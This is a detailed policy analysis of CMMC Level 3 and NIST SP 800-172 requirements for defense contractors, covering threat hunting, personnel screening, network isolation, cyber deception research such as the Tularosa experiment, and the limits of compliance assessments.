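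None of these figures compare companies that hunt for threats with similar companies that don't, and there seems to be little direct evidence of that kind. Team Cymru's *Voice of a Threat Hunter Report* comes closest to a claim of effectiveness. In its survey, 49% of respondents had suffered a major breach in the past year, and 72% of those said their hunting program played a key role in preventing or mitigating it. But respondents were judging their own or their colleagues' work, and a program cannot have prevented a major breach that happened. Team Cymru also sells threat intelligence, so it has a commercial interest.

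Academic research has mostly looked at how hunters work. *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes* draws on interviews of about an hour each with 11 participants, six of whom had worked with one of the researchers, a former government hunter. He could get access that outsiders could not, but the sample is small and tied to one department. *Unveiling the Hunter-Gatherers* (2024) draws on interviews with 22 experienced hunters about their daily practices. Interviews can show that many teams lack a defined process or struggle with turnover, but they can't measure how much sooner a team finds an intruder.

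Maxam and Davis also cite an analysis that found halving dwell time would cut the cost of an attack by about 30%, and an IBM estimate that breaches cost $1.12 million more on average if the victim takes over 200 days to contain them. IBM's costs include lost revenue, legal fees and investigations, but not what a rival military gains from a missile drawing, which would be the main loss here.

### Intruders that nobody finds

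Dwell time can only be calculated for intrusions that are discovered. An intruder who copies drawings for four years and leaves unnoticed is not counted in the median. Capable states would account for a disproportionate share of these missing cases, since they put the most effort into hiding. Ross and colleagues added attempts to avoid detection to the definition of an APT in their September 2025 draft of Revision 3.

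The 122-day median for espionage therefore covers only spies who were caught. It probably understates how long spies stay in general, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how many were never found.

For the same reason, better hunting can make the figures look worse. Suppose a group of contractors finds nine intrusions in a year, lasting 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 20, 30, 60 and 90 days. The median is 14. The next year they find the same nine, but new hunting teams also discover four old ones that had lasted 400, 500, 600 and 700 days. The median rises to 30, although the contractors are better off because they have removed four intruders who would otherwise have stayed. Some of the rise in Mandiant's median from 11 to 14 days could have a similar cause, though Mandiant attributes it largely to the number of long-running espionage and North Korean cases.

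Shorter intrusions don't always mean smaller losses. The intruder at the prime contractor needed 21 minutes from its first login to the upload. If it took everything it wanted that night, finding it after 14 days instead of 122 would not have prevented the theft. Early discovery would still stop it from collecting next year's designs or altering a drawing on the server, and the department would know sooner which drawings a rival had.

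A hunt that finds nothing is ambiguous for the same reason. The skilled team and the token program might both report three years without an intruder, and neither report alone would show whether the network was clean. DIBCAC could learn more from what each team searched for, how far back its logs went and which equipment it left out. Even a thorough hunt would not rule out an intruder that left no trace in the records.

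## Personnel screening and adverse information

The threat hunters at the prime contractor found the intruder because an administrator's account was active while the administrator was asleep. The same search would have found nothing if one of the company's own engineers had been stealing drawings during working hours from their usual computer.

SP 800-172 has two requirements about people who already have access. Requirement 3.9.1e covers checking whether people are trustworthy and checking again later. Requirement 3.9.2e covers protecting the systems once there is reason to doubt someone. The Defense Department adopted only 3.9.2e for CMMC Level 3.

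### What Level 3 leaves out

Under 3.9.1e, a contractor would carry out "enhanced personnel screening" and reassess people's positions and access to CUI at set intervals. NIST left the type of screening and the interval blank, and its only example of screening is additional background checks. It wanted the depth of vetting to match the risk that a person's position and access create. It also noted that agencies could use contracts to extend all or part of the government's own vetting to people who handle federal information at private companies.

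The requirement could therefore have meant almost anything from a yearly search of court records to a federal investigation of every engineer.

Level 3 contractors still have to do some screening, because Level 2 includes a basic requirement with nearly the same number. CSF Tools' *Personnel Security*, which reproduces NIST's text, lists 3.9.1 as a requirement to screen people before they get access to systems containing CUI. Requirement 3.9.2 covers protecting those systems when people leave or change jobs. Neither requires rescreening someone who stays in the same job, so an engineer screened in 2009 could still be opening missile drawings in 2027 based on that screening.

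### How the adverse information requirement works

Requirement 3.9.2e starts to matter when bad news arrives, and the contractor has no duty to go looking for it. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 3* (2024) lists four things that an assessor must find:

1. The contractor has identified the people with access to CUI.
2. It has defined adverse information about them.
3. It has identified the systems they can use.
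4. It has mechanisms to protect those systems if such information emerges.

Screening should cover more than the design team, because IT administrators and some employees of an outside monitoring firm can often open any folder on a server.

The guide takes its definition of adverse information from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees security clearances at defense companies. The definition covers anything that "negatively reflects the integrity or character of an individual". The guide narrows this broad wording by tying it to the person's ability to protect sensitive information, and gives two modest examples: sending sensitive information outside the company, and using unapproved software against company policy.

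The contractor writes the definition of adverse information that it uses. A definition that counted only criminal convictions would exclude an engineer's secret second job. An assessor who knew the guide might object, but the objective requires only that a definition exist.

The guide says adverse information might come from police reports, reported violations of company policy (including social media posts that directly violate it), or the suspension or revocation of a clearance. All three depend on someone else noticing a problem and telling the company. Police don't routinely notify employers of arrests, and the third applies only to employees who hold a clearance.

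The requirement doesn't specify who decides how to respond to adverse information. In the guide's example, a manager learns that an employee has been convicted of shoplifting and tells human resources, which confirms it with a criminal background check. The company then monitors the employee's access more closely and is ready to remove it. This division of work makes sense because human resources has the employment file and the security staff know which accounts the person has. A company would also need someone with the authority to cut off access before human resources finishes its inquiry.

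For requirement 3.9.2e, NIST suggests preventing or limiting the person's access, or auditing what they do, "while the adverse information is resolved". These are interim measures, so decisions about discipline and dismissal remain with the employer. The requirement sets no deadline, although the department gave the incident response team 24 hours. A contractor may also put off meeting 3.9.2e after a conditional pass, so it could start work on a critical program without any such procedure.

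### An engineer with a second employer

Suppose a colleague notices that a professional networking site lists one of the prime contractor's engineers as a "technical adviser" to a foreign valve manufacturer. Company policy requires employees to disclose outside work. The colleague tells human resources on Monday morning, and human resources finds no disclosure in the engineer's file.

At this point the company has a probable breach of policy, but the page could be years out of date, or the role could be an unpaid favor to a relative.

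The security manager looks up what the engineer can use: the drawing server, with folders for two missile programs, email, remote login, and an online workspace run by the heat-treatment firm. The workspace is easy to miss because disabling the engineer's company account might not end access to it.

Next, the manager removes the engineer's access to folders for the program the engineer no longer works on, blocks remote login and USB drives, and sets an alarm for bulk copying. Removing all access immediately would protect the drawings best, but it would alert the engineer, who might destroy evidence at home, and it would penalize someone who may only have forgotten a form. Monitoring without any restrictions would let more files leave. Under the partial restrictions, the engineer can still open the drawings needed that week and could photograph them on the screen.

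Then the manager reads the logs. There are two ways this could go:

| | Harmless | Serious |
|---|---|---|
| What the logs show | About 15 drawings opened each week, all for current work | The same, except for 340 drawings copied over two days in March, most from the old program |
| What the engineer says | The adviser role is unpaid, at a cousin's company | Nothing, on a lawyer's advice |
| What the company does | Records the disclosure and restores access | Removes all access, preserves the computer as evidence and calls its lawyers |

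In the serious case, the company would probably also have to report the loss to the Defense Department within 72 hours under the contract clause on cyber incidents. It might have an export control problem too, since sending missile drawings abroad generally requires a license.

In both cases, the company learned from the same web page whose logs to read, and the logs settled the matter. This makes 3.9.2e more useful than it looks, provided the logs exist. If the company keeps logs for only 90 days and the copying happened last year, it would have only the web page and the engineer's explanation.

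### Clearances and continuous vetting

A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may see classified information. CUI isn't classified, so someone who handles only CUI doesn't need a clearance. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, outside jobs, debts, drug use and much else, and let investigators collect records and interview acquaintances. Lying on the form is a federal crime.

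The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years, depending on the clearance level. It has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, terrorism, financial and public records for new information about cleared people. An alert prompts an official to look into it but does not by itself end the person's clearance.

| | Enhanced screening (3.9.1e) | Adverse information (3.9.2e) | Clearance with continuous vetting |
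|---|---|---|---|
| In Level 3? | No | Yes | Separate system |
| Who looks for information | The contractor, or the government if the contract provides for it | Nobody has to | The government |
| When | At intervals the agency sets | When information arrives | Before access, then continually |
| Who decides | The contractor, unless the contract says otherwise | The contractor | Government officials, under published guidelines |
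| Can the person appeal? | The requirement has no appeal | The requirement has no appeal | Usually, after receiving written reasons |

The guide takes its definition of adverse information from the clearance system but leaves out that system's reporting requirement and government review. A company must report adverse information about its cleared employees to DCSA, and the government decides what it means. Under 3.9.2e, the company can keep the information to itself and make its own decision. A manager who needs an employee to finish a project on time has an incentive to accept the employee's explanation.

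The government also has legal powers that employers lack. *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, cites executive orders and directives as its authority, including a 1993 presidential directive on reporting foreign contacts. A cleared engineer would have had to report many such contacts. Continuous vetting could still miss the valve manufacturer, because a salary paid into a foreign bank account may not appear in any US record.

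### What a private employer can find out

An employer usually can't search intelligence files or see a bank's reports of suspicious transactions. Former employers often confirm only job titles and dates. If the government suspends an employee's clearance, the company learns of the suspension but may have to decide about the employee's CUI access without knowing the reason.

US law limits the rest, though less than people sometimes assume:

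- **Background checks.** Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a report from a screening company needs the person's written permission. Before acting against the person because of the report, it must provide a copy and a summary of their rights. These rules generally don't apply when the employer's own staff look up a public web page or a court record.
- **Criminal records.** Federal anti-discrimination law doesn't ban their use, but a blanket exclusion can be illegal if it disproportionately affects a racial group and has little to do with the job. An arrest without a conviction is weak grounds for action.
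- **Lie detectors.** The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from using them for screening.
- **Social media.** Federal labor law protects many posts in which employees discuss pay or working conditions. Some states also forbid employers to demand passwords to personal accounts.
- **Company computers.** Employers can generally monitor these, especially if they have told staff. They have much less right to look into personal accounts.

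State laws further limit screening, particularly the use of credit reports and lawful activities outside work. A contractor with plants in several states may need different procedures for each. 3.9.1e could have required rechecking everyone every year, which would have meant repeating these procedures for people who had given no cause for concern.

An employer sees the person every day, which gives it an advantage over the government. It knows who has started working odd hours, who is angry about a missed promotion, and who has asked for drawings outside their own program. ND-ISAC's *CMMC Requirement PS.L3-3.9.2E*, a resource page from an information-sharing group for defense companies, points contractors to guidance on using this knowledge, from hiring through monitoring and training to closing accounts when the person leaves. Most of that guidance goes beyond what an assessor would require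 under 3.9.2e.

### Revision 3 replaces both requirements

In the September 2025 draft of SP 800-172 Revision 3, Ross and colleagues withdrew both 3.9.1e and 3.9.2e on the grounds that SP 800-171 Revision 3 already addressed them. SP 800-171 Revision 3 requires contractors to rescreen people under defined conditions and to disable accounts when they discover significant risks associated with the user.

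CMMC still uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which has neither duty. If the department adopted the draft's approach at Level 3 while leaving Level 2 on Revision 2, the adverse information requirement would disappear without a replacement. To avoid that, the department would have to update both levels together or keep 3.9.2e by some other means.

The draft adds two personnel requirements. One requires people to sign access agreements, including nondisclosure and conflict-of-interest agreements, before they get access to CUI. They must sign again when the agreements change or at intervals the agency sets. The engineer would have had to sign a statement about outside interests, which would make it harder to call the second job an oversight, though a determined spy would sign anyway.

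The other is to verify that people with access to CUI meet citizenship requirements, which the agency defines. Ross and colleagues note that organizations may decide to require US citizenship for critical programs. A contractor that did this on its own could break federal law, which restricts hiring discrimination based on citizenship but makes an exception where a law, regulation or government contract requires it. The exception would therefore protect the contractor if the agency wrote the requirement into the contract. Citizenship is easy to verify, but checking it wouldn't have helped in the valve manufacturer's case if the engineer was American.

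NIST had labeled the two withdrawn requirements as damage-limiting operations, but the draft labels both additions as penetration-resistant architecture, which moves the emphasis toward deciding who gets in. The draft also requires two people to approve the deletion of backups, which restrains a dishonest administrator even if no one knows the administrator is dishonest.

### Do checks predict harm?

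The evidence is limited, and most of it comes from studies of insiders who were caught. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney et al., 2005), by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage by insiders between 1996 and 2002. About 30% of the insiders had been arrested before. Brame and colleagues (2012) estimated, from a national survey that followed young Americans over time, that between 25% and 41% had been arrested by age 23 for something more serious than a minor traffic offense. The groups differ in age and period, so the comparison is rough, but arrest records don't seem to distinguish saboteurs very well, which weakens the case for criminal record checks.

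Behavior at work looks more promising. Keeney and colleagues found that 80% of the insiders had behaved in ways that worried other people before the attack. But the study had no comparison group of employees who behaved badly and never sabotaged anything, and there must be many of them. Investigators also look harder for warning signs once they know what happened. And the subjects were mostly disgruntled employees who wanted to cause damage, while someone secretly selling drawings has good reason to behave well.

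Lundquist, Pager and Strader (2018) compared recruits with and without felony-level records among about 1.3 million people who enlisted in the US military. Those with records had needed a special waiver to join. They left early at about the same rate as the others and were promoted faster. This suggests that a company would lose good people by rejecting everyone with a record, but it doesn't show that records never matter, because the military had picked these applicants carefully. The study also measured ordinary careers, which are a poor guide to the risk of espionage.

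The rarity of spies is a harder problem than any of these. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included 10 spies. Even a fairly accurate test, set to catch eight of the spies, would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. If the test were set to fail only about 40 innocent people, eight of the ten spies would pass. Background checks would have different error rates, but any check on a large group with very few spies has this problem. At a contractor with 200 engineers, the first setting would flag about 32, most likely none of them spies.

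This is a reason to prefer the mild responses that 3.9.2e allows. Reading the logs of 32 engineers is tedious, but a company can do it without harming anyone. Suspending or dismissing them would be unjust and would stop the work.

Continued checks can fail even with the government's full powers behind them. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, held a top secret clearance when he posted classified documents online. The Air Force inspector general reported in 2023 that some people in his unit knew about several suspicious incidents and did not fully report them. Single cases can't show how often vetting works, since nobody publishes a list of the spies it deterred. There also seems to be no public study of whether continuous vetting has reduced harm by insiders.

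The Teixeira case is relevant to 3.9.2e because his colleagues had adverse information about him. A contractor could have a good definition, an accurate list of systems and a written procedure, and still learn nothing because employees don't like reporting a coworker. None of the four assessment objectives covers whether employees report. An assessor could get some idea by asking how many reports the contractor received in the past year and what it did about the most recent one.

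## Isolation, trusted components and deception

A contractor cannot know which employee will open a malicious email or sell a drawing. Seven of Level 3's 24 enhanced requirements therefore limit what any one computer can connect to and run, whoever is using it. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 also includes defenses to mislead or disrupt an intruder who gets past those limits, but the Defense Department left them out of Level 3.

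### From a phished laptop toward the drawings

Suppose the prime contractor keeps its missile drawings in an enclave separated from the office network by a firewall. A state-backed group emails a purchasing clerk a false request for quotation, and the clerk types a password into a fake login page.

The group first tries the password from its own computer. Requirement 3.1.2e should block this attempt, because only equipment that the contractor owns, provides or issues may connect. In an example from the Department of Defense, a company installs a certificate, a digital proof of identity backed by a secret key, on each of its computers. Its VPN rejects any computer without one and checks the configuration of the rest.

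The department interprets "provides" broadly, though. A contractor can meet the requirement for another company's computers through a contract or agreement that specifies their configuration. The department adds that technical controls should limit the other company to the minimum access it needs. Those controls matter more than the agreement if an attacker takes over one of that company's computers.

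The group then sends a second email with an attachment that installs a program on the clerk's laptop. The group is now working from a company-issued computer, so 3.1.2e no longer blocks its access.

Under requirement 3.5.1e, computers must prove their identities to each other cryptographically before they connect. The proof must also resist replay, so that an attacker can't record one exchange and reuse it later. This would stop the group from setting up a fake drawing server to collect passwords, but not from connecting through the clerk's laptop, which can prove its identity. NIST accepts that checking at every connection may be impractical, so a contractor may check only periodically or when a computer first joins the network.

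NIST suggests keeping a laptop's secret key in protected storage such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that isolates keys from ordinary software. If the key is in an ordinary file, an attacker could copy it to another computer and pose as the laptop from anywhere.

Requirement 3.14.1e requires a contractor to verify that nobody has tampered with "security critical and essential software", using either a root of trust or cryptographic signatures. A root of trust is a component, ideally hardware, that the other checks depend on. When a computer starts, it verifies each layer of software before running it, beginning from that component, so malware can't easily hide underneath the operating system. A signature shows only that a file is the one its maker released. NIST considers hardware roots more secure, but signatures alone satisfy the requirement.

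The contractor also decides which software is essential. In one of the department's examples, a security team tests each program and adds its digital fingerprint to an approved list, and computers run only the programs on that list, so the attachment would be blocked. Another contractor might verify only its drawing software and security tools, and the attachment would run. Neither approach would stop an intruder who uses the operating system's own tools, because those are genuine.

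The group now turns off the laptop's logging and sets its program to start automatically. Under 3.4.2e, the contractor needs automated tools that compare each computer with its approved configuration, and it must remove or quarantine any that differ. The tools should detect these changes, but they might miss a program that stayed in memory and didn't change the settings.

Under the department's definition of quarantine, the laptop can stay on the network as long as it can't process, store or transmit CUI until someone fixes it. The group might therefore lose its route to the drawings but still use the laptop to attack other office computers. The department also lets software correct the settings while the laptop is running, without a full rebuild. That would turn the logging back on, but any passwords the group had already copied would still work.

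### Into the enclave and out again

The clerk needs to look at drawings to buy parts, so the enclave can't be closed to the office entirely. Requirement 3.13.4e leaves the type of isolation to the contractor, and the choice decides how much the group can take:

- **Logical isolation.** Software rules separate the enclave's traffic from the office's, and the clerk opens drawings directly through the firewall. The group could copy every drawing that the clerk's account can open.
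- **Partial isolation.** The drawings stay on a server and the clerk works through a remote desktop. In one of NIST's versions, files can leave only if two people approve. The group can still photograph the clerk's screen, but at one drawing a minute it would need more than eight hours to collect 500, in a session that would look nothing like a clerk's normal work.
- **Complete physical isolation.** The drawings are on dedicated computers, which in the strictest form have no connection to any other network. The group would need an accomplice or an infected USB drive, and the clerk would need a second computer.

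NIST warns that attackers can also target the isolation technology. If the group stole the firewall administrator's account, it could open the first design to anyone. NIST treats every connection across the boundary as remote access, even one from an administrator inside the company, so the basic requirements for remote access apply.

Requirement 3.1.3e covers what leaves the enclave. In the department's example, a device at the boundary reads a label on each file and lets a file marked as CUI go only to another area sufficiently certified to hold it. The label is the weak point because the device may not see one if the group packs the drawings into an encrypted archive, and in the example it checks destinations only for data it has identified as CUI. A contractor could close this gap by blocking everything unlabeled, but its engineers would complain more.

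NIST also mentions hardware that lets information flow in only one direction. With it, the contractor could bring software updates into the enclave without letting anything out, but it would need another way to send a drawing to the heat-treatment firm. That firm is also an approved destination. If the group controlled one of the firm's computers, it could wait for the prime contractor to send the drawing.

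Attackers can also get around the enclave through the factory, where machines may be too old for any of these checks. In the department's example for 3.14.3e, the requirement on specialized equipment, a company has government-supplied equipment whose settings it may not change. The company puts a bastion host, a hardened computer, in front of the equipment and routes every file through that host.

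Requirement 3.14.3e lets the contractor either apply the enhanced requirements to specialized equipment or put it on a separate network, but the department joins the two assessment objectives with "and". Read literally, the second objective makes the contractor segregate everything that is *not* specialized equipment. The department's explanation of the requirement still allows either option, and assessors would presumably follow that.

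If a contractor chose the stronger option each time, the group could still steal drawings, but only slowly and in a way that is easy to notice. A contractor that chose the weaker options could probably also pass the assessment, but the group might steal the whole folder in one night.

### The defenses that Level 3 left out

Four of the eleven requirements the department left out would have made the network harder for this group to understand or stay in.

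**Deception** (3.13.3e) means giving the intruder false information to act on. *NIST SP 800-172 3.13.3e*, a summary by the compliance publisher The Art of Service, describes three forms. Misdirection sends hostile activity into a fake environment, where defenders can watch it. Tainting plants data that proves theft if it later appears elsewhere. Disinformation includes decoy credentials, such as a false administrator's password left on the clerk's laptop. No employee would use that password, so an attempt to log in with it is a strong sign of an intruder.

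**Diversity** (3.13.1e) means using different products, so that one flaw doesn't expose every machine. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.13.1e* gives examples such as buying servers and desktop computers from different vendors and running one vendor's VPN inside another's. According to the same summary, uniform systems are cheaper to run. They are also easier to check against an approved configuration, so diversity makes 3.4.2e harder to meet. A contractor could maintain two approved configurations, but it would have to patch and test both.

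**Unpredictability** (3.13.2e) means varying routines so that an attacker can't plan around them. A contractor might change passwords at irregular intervals, do routine work at different times of day or rotate staff between roles, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.13.2e*. Varying routines can also make intruders harder to detect. The threat hunters at the prime contractor caught their intruder because administrators normally used the same ten computers. If the administrators had varied their habits, two strange logins on a Sunday would have been harder to spot. Level 3 does keep some unpredictability by calling for hunts at irregular intervals.

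**Regular rebuilding** (3.14.4e) would limit how long an intruder could keep access to any one computer. If the prime contractor reinstalled office laptops from a clean copy every 30 days, an intruder who arrived at a random time would keep access to a given laptop for 15 days on average and 30 at most. The typical espionage intrusion reported by Mandiant lasted 122 days.

The comparison overstates the benefit of rebuilding. If the contractor rebuilt a few laptops each day, the group could move to a newly rebuilt one before its current laptop's turn came. Rebuilding also leaves stolen passwords valid unless the contractor changes them at the same time, and it doesn't remove an intruder from the VPN server unless the schedule includes that server. Even so, rebuilding would force the group to keep moving, and each move would give the contractor another chance to detect it.

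### The Tularosa experiment

Of these four defenses, deception seems to have the best experimental evidence, most of it from one study. *The Tularosa study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes an experiment with over 130 red-teamers, professionals who attack networks with the owners' permission to find weaknesses. To the researchers' knowledge, it was the largest study of its kind with red-teamers. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) later analyzed how far the attackers got.

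The experiment had 139 participants. The researchers analyzed data from 123 of them, after dropping five because of data collection problems, ten because their sessions started late, and one who didn't fit the selection criteria. Each participant spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real computers. The researchers told them to act as an APT group that already had a foothold and wanted to learn as much as possible without spoiling later operations.

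The researchers randomly varied whether participants faced 50 additional decoys and whether they were warned, in one vague sentence, that there might be deception on the network. The decoys answered scans almost exactly as real computers would but resisted every attack. One of the four resulting groups received a false warning.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, false warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
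|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analyzed | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Detected EternalBlue attacks, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| EternalBlue failure messages, group total | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3,015 | 1,098 |

The researchers had left several computers open to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows. Participants who faced decoys reported far fewer successful break-ins, and the difference was statistically significant. The paper gives an average of 1.4 for the two decoy groups combined, which doesn't fit their separate averages of 2.3 and 1.9, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

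The result for stolen files is less certain. The researchers found evidence that 13 participants without decoys had taken valuable files, compared with six who faced decoys. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055), although the paper's discussion calls it significant.

The decoys were convincing. Half the computers were decoys, and 52% of the commands that named a particular computer named a decoy, about what random choice would produce. Only one expert correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real computers for fakes. Using the common term for a decoy that traps attackers, the participant wrote, "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot."

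The most useful finding for a contractor is that every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before reporting a successful attack on a real computer. The first alarm came after about 21 minutes on average for those without a warning and 12 minutes for those with one. False alarms should also be rare, because ordinary employees have no reason to contact a decoy.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues argue that decoys work best when the attacker knows there may be deception, but the evidence is mixed. Warned participants aimed an average of 3.4 attacks at decoys, compared with 1.7 for unwarned participants, and the researchers count these attacks as wasted effort. But only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 who faced decoys without a warning. The researchers think this means the warned group had made less progress, but the warning could also have made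 people more careful. They reply that the warned group kept triggering decoy alarms throughout the day. The evidence better supports a more modest conclusion, that decoys can still work when attackers have been warned.

The false warning by itself had no statistically significant effect, although some of those who received it blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist. The researchers suspect that their simulated network had too few of the ordinary faults that a suspicious attacker might mistake for a trap.

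They also compared the groups on many measures and, for lack of space, left out the comparisons that showed no significant difference. Some of the published differences may therefore be due to chance, but the overall pattern, which holds from the first attacks through to the theft of files, probably is not.

Later work has mostly reused the same data. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* (2023), a dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School, reanalyzed the network traffic from Tularosa and called deception "a powerful but underutilized practice". Because it used data from the same participants, it isn't an independent replication. No later experiment published up to 2026 seems to have involved as many professional attackers.

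### Would decoys fool a state?

Red-teamers are a much better stand-in for state attackers than the students and anonymous internet users in many earlier studies, because they use similar tools and break into networks for a living. But as Ferguson-Walter and colleagues admit, nobody has documented well how red-teamers' behavior differs from that of real intruders.

Some differences probably favor a state attacker. The participants had one day, while over half of them said a typical job takes a week or more. They also risked nothing if caught. One wrote that they had probably wasted a lot of time looking for the deception, which a spy with a valuable foothold would be less likely to do. A patient group could study the network for months, and perhaps buy the same decoy product to learn its quirks.

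A more basic problem is that state attackers may not need to explore the network. Participants had to scan it to find targets, and the scanning set off the alarms. A group that controls the clerk's laptop can read the clerk's email and shortcuts, learn which server holds the drawings and go straight there. Fifty decoys that no employee uses would not detect that group.

Decoy passwords and decoy drawings might catch that group, because it would find them on the path it was already following. Tularosa didn't test either, so the case for them rests more on reasoning than on data. The decoys it tested were deliberately basic. The researchers expect commercial decoys, which can let an attack appear to succeed, to do better. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

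The experiment also had no human defenders. It measured how much the decoys slowed attackers and how early the alarms went off, but an early alarm helps a contractor only if somebody acts on it. Level 3 contractors do have a security operations center to receive such alarms.

A state group that suspected deception might decide the prime contractor wasn't worth attacking. That would protect the prime contractor's network, but the group could turn to the heat-treatment firm, which needs only Level 2.

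### Why the department might have left deception out

The rule lists the adopted requirements but gives no reasons for omitting the others, so any explanation is a guess. The obvious candidates are cost, immaturity and difficulty of assessment.

NIST warns, in text that Open Security Architecture reproduces, that concealment and misdirection may add to a system's "complexity and management overhead". The Tularosa study used lightweight virtual machines as decoys, and 50 of them need not be expensive, but keeping them believable as the real network changes takes more work. They would also interfere with other Level 3 tools. The automated inventory would keep finding 50 extra computers and setting off the decoys' alarms, so staff would have to write exceptions.

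This is a good argument against requiring elaborate deception from every Level 3 contractor, but a much weaker one against requiring a few decoys, which would cost far less than staffing a security operations center around the clock.

**Maturity.** Several companies already sold decoy systems when Ferguson-Walter and colleagues published in 2021, but the evidence was thin, with one large experiment on a simulated network. The department adopted threat hunting even though there is little direct evidence that it shortens intrusions. If the department left out deception because it was immature, it applied that standard unevenly.

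Deception depends on the intruder not knowing which systems are fake, but a contractor has to show its assessor everything. It would have to list its decoys in its inventory and describe them in its security plan, and anyone who stole those documents would know which servers to avoid. Tularosa suggests that a general warning does little harm, so the department could have announced that every Level 3 contractor uses decoys. That finding doesn't cover a leaked list of decoy addresses, which the contractor would have to protect as carefully as the drawings.

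An assessor can easily check a simple decoy by connecting to it from a laptop and seeing whether an alarm reaches the security operations center. But an assessor couldn't judge whether an organization meets NIST's full requirement to confuse and mislead adversaries, because that depends on what a foreign intelligence officer would believe.

The department could have avoided this problem by filling in NIST's blank, as it did for other vague requirements. It could have required only decoy computers and decoy passwords that raise an alarm. None of the three reasons is very persuasive against that narrower version. A contractor can still choose to install decoys, but they would earn it none of the 24 points.

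## Whether an assessment can verify resistance to a skilled attacker

Many of Level 3's 24 requirements are hard to assess for the same reason deception is. The Defense Department wants contractors to withstand skilled attackers, but its assessors see the defenses working when no skilled attacker is targeting them.

The program rule, in the eCFR, defines an assessment as testing or evaluating controls to see how far they are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The definition ties that outcome to meeting the security requirements, so an assessor who confirms that a contractor meets the wording of a requirement has done what the rule asks, and DIBCAC doesn't have to decide whether the contractor would stop a state attacker.

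### What the three methods can show

The Department of Defense says in its guide for Level 3 assessors that interviews show what staff believe, documents show what the company intends, and tests show what it has or hasn't done. The department prefers tests and expects most objectives to need one.

A test works well for the rule that only the contractor's own equipment may connect. The Defense Department suggests asking the contractor to demonstrate that a device it doesn't own can't connect, and the result is easy to see. But the test covers only conditions chosen in advance, and a skilled attacker looks for others. Blocking an outside device doesn't show whether the contractor could stop a group that already controls a purchasing clerk's company laptop.

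People may also behave differently during a test. An analyst in the security operations center will probably be careful when an assessor asks them to investigate a sample alert on a weekday morning, but a real alert might arrive at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, along with thirty false ones.

The department's chief information officer can accept a different security measure as equally effective. If that happened before the assessment and the contractor's environment hasn't changed since, the assessors mark the requirement as met without judging effectiveness themselves.

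### Which requirements an assessor can confirm

The 24 requirements differ a good deal in how much an assessor can learn by watching. A rough sort looks like this:

| What an assessor can confirm | Requirements |
|---|---|
| That the defense does its job, mostly by watching it work | Own equipment only (3.1.2e), trusted component store (3.4.1e), detection of misconfigured components (3.4.2e), inventory (3.4.3e), mutual authentication (3.5.1e), blocking unknown components (3.5.3e), software integrity (3.14.1e), specialized equipment (3.14.3e) |
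| That the defense works, though its strength depends on the design the contractor chose | Information transfer (3.1.3e), isolation (3.13.4e) |
| That the activity exists, though its value depends on how well people do it | Training and exercises (3.2.1e, 3.2.2e), security operations center (3.6.1e), response team (3.6.2e), adverse information (3.9.2e), threat intelligence (3.11.1e, 3.14.6e), threat hunting (3.11.2e), analytics (3.11.3e), security rationale (3.11.4e), effectiveness review (3.11.5e), supply-chain risks (3.11.6e, 3.11.7e), penetration testing (3.12.1e) |

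Some of these placements are debatable. Software integrity, for example, could go in the second row because the contractor decides which software to verify. But a few changes would not alter the overall pattern. The last row has 14 requirements, including all 11 that NIST labeled as damage-limiting operations. Those operations defend against an intruder who has already got in, which is the main purpose of Level 3.

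Six of the seven requirements that a contractor may not defer are also in the last row. The department is therefore least willing to allow delay on activities whose quality its assessors will find hardest to judge.

The guide's questions on threat hunting suggest that assessors can still ask about quality, but under the guide only the assessment objectives are authoritative. An assessor who thought a contractor's threat hunters were poor would have to connect that judgment to an objective, and the objectives mostly cover whether the contractor does something rather than how well.

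### The yearly penetration test

Two of the requirements come closest to testing an outcome. The first is 3.12.1e, which calls for a penetration test at least annually or after significant security changes. An assessor must find three things:

1. The contractor has identified its automated scanning tools.
2. It has identified the tests that experts will carry out by hand.
3. It conducts penetration tests on the required schedule, using both.

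None of the three concerns what the testers found or how far they got.

NIST describes a standard method in which testers start with full knowledge of the system, list its likely weaknesses and check which ones they can exploit. This finds flaws efficiently, but it differs from a red-team exercise, in which testers imitate a real attacker and try to avoid detection. NIST says only that organizations "may also" use red teams.

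The contractor chooses the testers and limits what they may do. It can also define the scope of the test, since the department does not expect a contractor to test everything. To keep tests objective, the department warns against using internal testers who report to the network's defenders or outside testers hired by the head of network defense. In the department's example, however, the contractor hires the same outside firm each year through a contract that its chief information officer manages. At many companies, that officer is also responsible for defending the network.

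DIBCAC mostly reviews documents. Assessors can ask for samples of penetration test plans, reports and recommended fixes, and can interview the testers. NIST suggests that they also test the "automated mechanisms" that support penetration testing, meaning the contractor's scanning tools. The guide does not call for DIBCAC to attack the network itself.

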